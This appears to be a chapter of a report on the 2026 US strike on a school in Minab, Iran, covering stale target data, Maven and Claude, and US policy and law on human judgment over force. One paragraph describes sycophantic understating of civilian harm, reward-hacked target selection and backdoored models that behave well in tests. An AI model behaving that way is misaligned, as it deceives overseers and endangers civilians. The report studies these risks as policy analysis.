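On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The site had once been part of a naval base, and US target records still listed it as military years after it became a school. US forces used the Maven Smart System in the attack on Iran, and published accounts differ on how much it contributed to the mistake.

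### The strike and the dead

The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* pieces together the morning from video, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Staff at the school decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. At 10:15 Iran's state media announced that schools were closing nationwide. Some children were still waiting for a parent when the strike hit the school, at about 10:45 according to the provincial governor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

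The attack hit at least five buildings in a walled compound that the school shared with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school. The missile therefore probably hit the building it was aimed at, which planners had chosen because they were wrong about what it was.

Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, spent months identifying the dead from public sources. It named 157 people, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 26 school staff. It puts the total between 157 and 168. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported on the strike in September, and Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives the same figures for total deaths and children, crediting them to "independent investigators". Minab's prosecutor counted 156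 dead, 120 of them schoolchildren. Early U.S. news reports gave higher figures, such as at least 165 in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and at least 175 in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Airwars' count deserves the most weight because everyone in it has been identified. Any figure was hard to check because Iran had shut down the internet and kept out most foreign journalists, and families feared punishment for speaking to them.

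On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had attributed the strike to outdated target data. According to Human Rights Watch's (2026) summary of that report, the inquiry found the United States responsible for a Tomahawk missile strike on the school. President Donald Trump had suggested that Iran was to blame.

### How a school stayed on the target list

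Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base as one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The Defense Intelligence Agency nevertheless labeled the building a target and passed that information to Central Command, which ran the campaign, Gizmodo reports.

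In 2019, one analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. Nobody had linked that tool to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders.

Other staff reviewed the building several times, but none updated the database. Senator Kaine's office complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Validation was unlikely to catch the mistake while the file described the school as a naval building.

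Repeated reviews add much less protection when every reviewer uses the same file, so the reviewers needed the 2019 note as a separate source. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing that a building has changed use. If four reviewers use separate sources and their mistakes are unrelated, all four will miss the change in 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of cases. If all four rely on one outdated entry, they may all miss it whenever the first does, in 20% of cases.

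The imagery used was also seven years old, according to a New York Times finding reported by The Decoder. That would date it to about 2019, some three years after the fence appeared. It should therefore already have shown the fence and the second entrance, so its age cannot be the whole explanation.

But a fence does not prove that the building behind it is a school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared newer images with older ones. Someone who already believed the building was naval would have seen a walled building at a naval base.

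The core of the database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand. In 2020, Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing flaws in the database. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data that US forces had for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. A spokesperson for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both MIDB and MARS, did not directly address the flaws or the delay and instead referred to the thoroughness of the agency's analysts.

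Target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, might still have caught the mistake. US doctrine makes vetting optional, though one former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested formal vetting.

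Commanders also seem to have had a more general warning that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date. Common Dreams relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that senior officers received messages saying this but went ahead for reasons of "expediency". Analysts had not managed to update everything before the strikes began.

If this is right, it is the most damaging evidence against the commanders. They may not have known about the school, since a warning about a whole list does not identify the bad entries. But they could have held back the oldest entries, or those in towns, until someone had rechecked them. A surprise attack on a base's missile launchers may not be able to wait, but a strike on a building at the edge of the compound probably could have.

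The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian deaths. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply reduced the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered in 2022. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, said the cuts stopped its work on updating "no-strike lists", the Pentagon's records of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

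This is probably too simple, because much of the trouble began before the cuts. Bryant said that staff knew the no-strike list was out of date while he worked there. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career for two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism. He could barely find people for the jobs even in 2017. The cuts removed one of the few chances to find the mistake, but nobody can say whether a fully staffed office would have reached this school in time.

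### Minutes per target

O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces, with help from Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets for US forces in the first 38 days. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all US strikes.

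How long could anyone have spent on each target? Suppose ten reviewers are always on duty and do nothing else:

10 reviewers × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 14,400 minutes

Dividing 240 hours of review time among 1,000 targets gives 14.4 minutes per target, assuming the reviewers do no other work. If two people must each spend 14.4 minutes on every target, they can check only 500 targets in that time. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets, so the true time per target could be far higher or lower.

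The result also depends on when the review takes place. The compound in Minab was a deliberate target, the military's term for one that staff select in advance. According to Albergotti, it was probably on a list that US forces had compiled over decades, and people would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. In the table, the same ten reviewers are on duty and only their available time varies.

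| When the ten reviewers work | Targets | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| The first 24 hours of the war | 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
| An average day in the first 38 days | About 342 | About 42 minutes |
| The 48 hours before the war | 1,000 | 28.8 minutes |
| The 30 days before the war | 1,000 | 7.2 hours |

The pace of the first day therefore doesn't by itself explain the strike on the school. The building had stood in the same place for years, and the military could have checked it at any time since 2019. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and Albergotti thinks a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster. A reviewer could have run that search even in 14 minutes, but only if the procedure called for it or something about the building raised a doubt.

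Pace matters more for targets that appear during the war, such as a launcher on a road, because nobody can review them beforehand. A faster pace also multiplies the mistaken strikes caused by errors in the records. If one record in 200 wrongly described a civilian building as military, an attack on 1,000 sites would hit five such buildings, and an attack on 13,000 would hit 65. An army that could strike only 50 sites a day would make this mistake about once every four days, so it would have some time to discover the first mistake before repeating it.

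Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed, but that their users may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the systems mainly serve to generate as many possible targets as they can. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, so the speed did not bring the quick result that might have been used to justify it.

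### What part AI played

In the weeks after the strike, people with knowledge of the campaign mostly doubted that the software was to blame. Anonymous officials told The New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause and suggested human error, Gizmodo reports. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who study satellite photos and build target lists before a war. By their account, the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this target had been on file for years. But Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had played a role.

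In September, Bloomberg published a different account, based on officials involved in an unreleased internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the investigators' findings: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. A French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, specifies excessive use of Maven. Both headlines go further than these findings by singling out AI, or Palantir's AI in the French one, which the investigators listed as one cause among several.

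The two accounts are mostly about different questions, so they conflict less than the headlines suggest. The sources in March explained that people had entered the wrong label and other people had failed to correct it. The officials in September also explained why nobody caught it before the strike, which they said was partly because staff relied on software for work that used to take analysts hours.

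Both can be true, because Maven draws on existing records, and a fixed site with a high-confidence label can rank highly even if its entry is old. If Maven recommended the compound, it repeated a human mistake and made it more convincing. An analyst who finds a years-old entry in a database may wonder whether it is out of date, but the same entry looks recently confirmed when it appears on a current map beside live video and a list of available aircraft.

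They do disagree on one point. "Not AI" is too strong if staff trusted the system too much, because that trust was then part of the cause. Albergotti also argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because software can compare old and new images in detail and take in far more information than people can. Software may be capable of this, but US forces had such software in February and the school was still on the list.

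The order of the checks may be the reason. Albergotti describes a common practice in which human reviewers who noticed something odd would send the target on for a computer comparison of old and new images. A target would therefore reach the software best suited to finding a new wall only after a person had doubts about it. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for the school.

The September account probably deserves more weight on why the checks failed, because its sources took part in the review and had six more months of evidence. But those sources are anonymous officials, who might prefer to blame the software if they approved the target, or the officer who approved it if they support the software. If the review were published, others could check the account against it.

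Claude's role is even less clear. The Decoder reports that the model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Defense One has disputed that Claude recommended targets at all. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike. A company can apparently supply a model for use in a war without learning afterward how it was used.

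US forces had made comparable mistakes without Maven in its present form. Crootof (2026) cites a strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. Crootof calls Minab "yet another preventable tragedy—with an AI twist". The comparison supports those who blame the institution first. It doesn't show that the software was blameless, because an army with a history of bad target records should have expected that a faster system would lead to more attacks based on them.

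### More AI as the remedy

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the targeting system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

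There is a good case for checking targets with software. The evidence about the school was public, and software can search maps, business listings and recent images for every target on a list, even those that nobody suspects are errors. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review.

Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, and 10 of them are civilian buildings. Software with the same error rates as the truck detector on the country road would flag 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 50 others. At half an hour per site, ten analysts could examine all the flagged sites in about three hours. Most of the flags would be wrong, but these false alarms would take up analysts' time rather than put a farmer in danger. Software with an unimpressive error rate can be very useful if its errors only delay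 a strike.

An analyst who gets used to the new check may treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound, and so look at the tenth building less carefully than before. This is automation bias again, and overreliance on AI was reportedly among the causes of the original mistake. Public information also has gaps. A village clinic may have no website or map entry, so the software would tend to miss the places that outsiders know least about. An enemy could also list a barracks as a school.

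Another objection is that the military already had a correct flag, the analyst's note from 2019, which never reached commanders. If CNN's sources are right, officers then received warnings about the whole list and proceeded anyway. People can miss or ignore a machine's flag in the same way. A flag would help much more under a rule that nobody may strike a flagged site until a named person has cleared it and recorded why. The tighter procedures may include such a rule, but their public description is too general to tell.

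The new check also does not repair the records, because Maven cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World. If software catches a bad entry and nobody fixes it in MIDB, planners may encounter the same entry in the next war, perhaps with a different tool. Some defense officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence could cause another such strike.

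The change seems worth making, because a search that takes little effort might have saved the school. But the change is a weak substitute for finishing the new database, connecting the other tools to it and hiring people to keep it current. Central Command could also test the check by planting converted schools and clinics in a practice list and reporting how many the software and the analysts each find.

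### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. On May 19 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. This was the closest a senior official had come to admitting responsibility. Trump said in the summer that he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us."

By July, much of the investigative work was complete and Central Command was reviewing the findings, according to the Associated Press. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, says a separate review of the intelligence had also fallen behind. The difficulty of the case does not easily explain the delay, since one of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake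 had happened. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 strike in Kabul and gave details in less than a month.

More than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth in March to ask how the military had used AI in the strikes. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Republican Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, also said Congress had not received enough information.

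The UN mission published its conclusions first. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike that killed 22 civilians the same day at a sports center and homes in the city of Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires for a conviction. Human Rights Watch had argued in March that the findings already showed a violation of the laws of war and not a "blameless mistake", because the military had not taken all feasible precautions.

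A State Department official dismissed the UN report as not credible and pointed out that Trump had withdrawn the United States from the UN Human Rights Council, but neither point addresses the evidence. The mission had written to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev. It had also worked without access to Iran, whose government answered only about a quarter of its requests for information. The same report accuses the Iranian government of crimes against humanity for killing and torturing protesters, so it is hard to accuse the mission of favoring Tehran.

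The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late September, and there is no public sign that it has done so since, or that anyone has lost their post or faced charges. On November 22 Iran's government said it had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. No court or independent outlet seems to have confirmed the cases.

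Central Command changed Maven without first publishing what had gone wrong. Hudson objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike gravely harms civilians. A pause in the middle of a war would have real drawbacks, but it need not cover every attack. After Minab, commanders could have paused strikes only on fixed sites whose records nobody had checked in recent years, and kept attacking launchers they could see.

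## United States policy on human judgment over force

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits autonomous weapons, though many need approval from senior officials. It does not cover software that only recommends targets, such as the Maven Smart System. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days. Three months after that deadline, there is no public sign of a new version.

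### What the directive requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023 with new material on AI. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for it and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft identification experiments, told reporters that the reissue was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself counts as autonomous. If a person can step in and stop an attack, the weapon is still autonomous but is called "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

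Under the glossary's definition, the software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. The weapon stays semi-autonomous as long as the operator controls the decision about which targets to engage.

The definition does not depend on how the operator reached that decision, so an officer who quickly clicks "accept" a hundred times counts as having selected a hundred targets.

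The directive never defines "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the phrase may not rule out the hundred clicks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement at the United Nations in which the United States explained that it had left the phrase vague on purpose because the right level depends on the situation. This is reasonable, since a crew with 27 seconds to stop a missile can't do what planners can do in a month, and one fixed standard wouldn't suit both. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show that a commander fell short of the standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* makes this objection and describes an officer who authorizes a strike while being in the loop "in name only".

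Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions off. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or get further input from the operator. If Ukraine's lock-on drones were American, this last rule would apply to a drone whose target drove from an open road into a village.

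### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before forces can use it, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must approve it. Among other things, the officials verify that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets" and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

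The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, and some software falls outside the directive altogether.

| System | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a truck its pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless a person stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous, used for defense | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank and attacks it | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
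| Software that ranks targets but controls no weapon | Not a weapon system | Directive does not apply |

The exemption from senior review for defensive systems covers only supervised weapons that target equipment, not people, and that protect bases, ships or vehicles from attacks that are very fast or very numerous. The Patriot's auto-fire mode would seem to qualify. The need to fire quickly justifies automation, but it is a poor reason to skip a review that takes place years before any missile arrives. The Patriot killed three allied airmen in 2003 in this kind of defensive role. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing and training rules.

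The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes the word "intended", so a weapon can qualify because of how the military chooses to use it. Just Security describes the Altius, an Anduril drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still has to approve each attack. If a commander later wanted to use such a drone without that approval, the directive would require a senior review first, even if the change took only a new software setting.

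It is also unclear how broad a "specific target group" can be. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a commander sends drones after a formation that an aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometers an hour, each could be up to 10 kilometers away, within an area of about 314 square kilometers. If the drones search that area and attack any tank they find, it is no longer clear that a person selected the target.

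The Russian drone that operators reportedly sent to a gas station in Zaporizhzhia would be just as hard to classify under the US definitions. It is autonomous if its target is "propane tanks," which is a general type. But "the propane tanks at this gas station" sounds like a discrete group that a person chose, which would make the drone semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, even though the danger to the customers would be the same.

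### Software that recommends but does not fire

The directive, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves out the software that now matters most. Maven, for example, can rank a building first as a target and propose an aircraft to bomb it without being covered by the directive. They argue that policymakers have neglected such tools because they wrongly presume that advice leaves human judgment intact, when the software has already structured the decision before a person makes it.

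The directive's glossary seems to support their reading. It mentions software that prioritizes "selected targets", meaning targets an operator has already chosen. Maven ranks candidates before anyone has chosen, so its ranking influences the choice the directive leaves to the operator.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also worry about failures that older software did not have. A language model may give staff the answers they want, for example by underestimating civilian harm when a high estimate would block the mission. A model trained with rewards may learn to propose targets that are easy to confirm instead of those that matter. An enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but misbehaves when a certain trigger appears. Researchers have seen these failures in experiments with leading AI models, but the memo does not show that any has occurred in a military system.

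The best argument against extending the directive to decision support is that it addresses a different danger, which is that an autonomous weapon can attack with no person there to catch an error. With decision support, a person still decides, and the laws of war and the rules of engagement bind that person whatever the software recommended. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) maintains that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran. An extension could also cover almost anything that influences targeting, including maps and databases, and three senior officials can't review every update to all of them.

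This is a good argument against sending all such software through senior review, but a much weaker one for having no equivalent rule. It assumes that the person's decision is a real check, which the experiments on machine advice give reason to doubt. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates targets, ranks them or pairs them with weapons, and could require testing but not the three signatures.

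Some of the memo's remedies would take a lot of time. It proposes that people carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. With 1,000 targets, three stages before the strike and ten minutes per review, that is 500 hours, or 25 hours for each member of a 20-person cell. An army has time to do this for a list it has compiled over years, but not for launchers that may drive away within the hour. The memo also proposes naming one person as accountable for each engagement, which would take far less time.

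Simply adding decision support to the existing text would also leave a gap. The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets. This definition does not clearly cover an attack that goes as planned against a mislabeled target. The planners of the Minab strike did not intend to hit a school, but they probably did intend to hit that building.

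### Rules for buying the software

Purchasing rules could help preserve human judgment over force, because the Pentagon can refuse to pay for software that fails a test. The current rules suit weapons better than software. The directive ties its reviews to formal development and fielding, which are easy to identify for a missile but harder to identify for software like Maven, whose developers released new versions of its algorithms every 90 days.

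A substantial change to an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can trigger a new senior review. The directive does not require this for decision-support systems. During 2026, officials replaced Claude in Maven with other language models. If Maven had been an autonomous weapon, they would at least have had to consider whether the replacements differed enough to need new approval.

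Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose acquisition standards for the whole Pentagon. Suppliers would have to show that their software resists manipulation and follows its users' intent, disclose where its workings can't be interpreted, and provide a readable record of its reasoning. The last requirement would be hard to enforce, since a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Congress has already told the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a standard way to assess AI models, and the memo calls for more testing in the meantime.

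Testing before purchase would not be enough, because a model that works in one region may fail in another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend sending data and evaluation teams to the combatant commands to help develop and deploy these tools. Such a team could notice that an algorithm was performing worse in snow before staff had relied on it for a month.

### The order to revise the directive

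On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11), which tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The sentence ordering the update does not mention human judgment, although the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and clear lines of accountability.

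A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) objected to the short deadline and to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He feared that hasty changes would cause friendly fire and civilian deaths.

Gallego's most original point is that if an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in a country that hosts US forces, that country might close its bases or airspace to them. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an accident, which might harm the United States more than losing the weapon in battle. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk. He also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, which suggests that he wants the update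 to cover those systems.

He asked for answers by June 26. In the week after he sent the letter, before that deadline, he had not heard back, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that his team had written the 2023 version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But the Patriot's identification system had failed in many training exercises before 2003, and nobody had properly fixed it, even though soldiers have a strong interest in weapons that don't kill them.

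The revision could also improve the directive. An article in Just Security says the Pentagon should state how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and explain how the directive applies to AI agents. An agent that gathers data, drafts a plan and carries out several steps of it does not clearly count as a "weapon system", even if its plan ends with a strike. Yearly reviews make sense because, as Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS, a policy in this field can be outdated in six months.

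On September 8, five days after the deadline, *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) still described the rewrite only as something the president had ordered. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished a version without publishing it. Until it publishes one, nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether the new version still requires human judgment.

### The unpublished targeting doctrine

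In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how all the services choose and attack targets. The public learned of the change on June 25, when Bloomberg reported on the text. Only the 2018 edition is public.

Current practice assumes that a person starts each action. Amoussou (2026) reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine envisages systems in which AI could start certain steps while a person supervises. Wondrasek quotes the phrase "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" from Bloomberg's report and concludes that it ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger.

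That goes further than the quoted words, because "actions" could mean many things. Software might redirect a drone for a second look at a suspected launcher while an officer watches, which carries little risk and might prevent a mistake. It might also nominate a target, pick an aircraft and proceed unless someone objects within 20 seconds. In both cases a person moves from being in the loop to being on the loop, but only in the second could someone die because a distracted officer failed to object.

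Officials told Bloomberg that the military's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that commanders keep control of every engagement. The doctrine reportedly warns against relying too heavily on AI output "without human oversight". It also says that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, but offers no ethical guidelines for them. The Pentagon could clarify which steps AI may start by publishing a list of them.

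The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". It defines autonomous weapons as those that need no further intervention by an operator, and then explains how to get them approved. The military may have kept a person in the loop every time, but it could change that practice without breaking the directive.

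### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, whose model Claude ran inside Maven, had a dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 over who sets the limits on military AI. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Anthropic used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement.

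The Pentagon says the law and its own policies already set the limits. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. Hegseth called Anthropic's chief executive an "ideological lunatic", according to CNN. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ended, the two sides went to court, and by October the Pentagon had reportedly stopped using Anthropic's tools.

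The government then used NSPM-11 to write its view into its terms for suppliers in general. The memorandum limits suppliers' ability to disable, degrade or materially modify a system, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Suppliers would need federal approval to disable or degrade a critical system, according to Small Wars Journal. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

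The government has a strong case against letting a company cut off a planning staff's software in the middle of a battle because the company objects to the battle. The staff could lose soldiers, and voters can't remove the company's executives. But declaring in advance what a product is not fit for is quite different from switching it off in wartime, and can provide useful safety information. If the maker of a model thinks it too unreliable to choose targets unsupervised, a buyer should want to know why before deciding to overrule the maker.

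Human Rights Watch sees the dispute as part of a wider retreat, citing Hegseth's January 2026 memo on AI, which apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate judgment. The omission may reflect the Pentagon's priorities, but the directive still contained the requirement, and NSPM-11 and the Pentagon's June statement treated the directive as in force.

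Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have kept Claude out of the war on Iran. Maven recommends targets and people approve them, so it is not a fully autonomous weapon by the company's definition or the Pentagon's. Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). That assurance would not rule out a strike like the one on the school in Minab, since nobody claims that software made the final decision there.

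### A new command and the bills in Congress

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. The command does not exist yet, and creating a unified command requires a law. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets the schedule. The Pentagon is to discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of December, propose a commander to Trump by January 7, and have the command partly working by October 1, 2027. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

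The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. It would have "service-like authorities", which could put buying weapons and using them under the same commander. Directive 3000.09 mostly separates these jobs. The service secretaries develop weapons and submit them for review, while combatant commanders must use them only as approved. Special Operations Command already has both kinds of duties, so there is a precedent. But a commander ordered to field drones quickly would have less reason to volunteer one for a slow review. The revised directive could assign the testing to someone outside the command.

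Members of Congress have proposed putting some of the rules into law, which a defense secretary could not rewrite alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defense bill on June 10. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill stresses human judgment and responsibility but largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and would write some of the directive's testing rules into law.

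The Senate bill would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the standard to planning software, which the directive does not cover. But the bill does not explain what that judgment would look like, so courts and inspectors would have little to enforce.

A House committee took a more direct approach with a provision that would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. An expert named Clark told the magazine that ordinary planning has checks because many people with different expertise take part, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan. Extending the directive would take careful drafting, because its main categories depend on who selects a target for a weapon, and planning software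 might draft options without selecting one.

The House and Senate have to agree on one text before any of this binds the Pentagon. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Senate bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. As NOTUS describes the provision, it would probably not cover a strike like the one in Minab, because people had approved the target and the missile went where they sent it. To learn of such mistakes, lawmakers would have to extend the requirement to strikes in which software recommended the target.

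## International law, responsibility and the United Nations talks

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds the people who plan, approve and carry out an attack, whatever software advised them. This law has no special rules for advice from machines. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to work on a text until 2028, without deciding whether it will be binding. The talks have largely left out software that only recommends targets.

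### Identifying a lawful target

A 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main duties of an attacker. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but both accept the core duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and civilian buildings from military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it would bring a definite advantage at the time. The label "barracks" is not enough to establish this, because the building's status depends on who uses it now. When in doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school or house is not in military use. Since 2023 the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has told commanders to make a similar presumption unless their information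 indicates otherwise.

The protocol does not specify how much doubt is too much. An officer might argue that a machine's score of 90% is good enough, since human informants make mistakes too. But the score may be badly wrong, as it was with the Air Force's experimental recognizer. Even if the scores are accurate on average across a whole list, an officer must still check one man's file if it could settle the doubt about him.

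Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so better software can raise the standard. If a program can search business listings for every target within minutes, planners who skip the search have less excuse than planners without such a tool.

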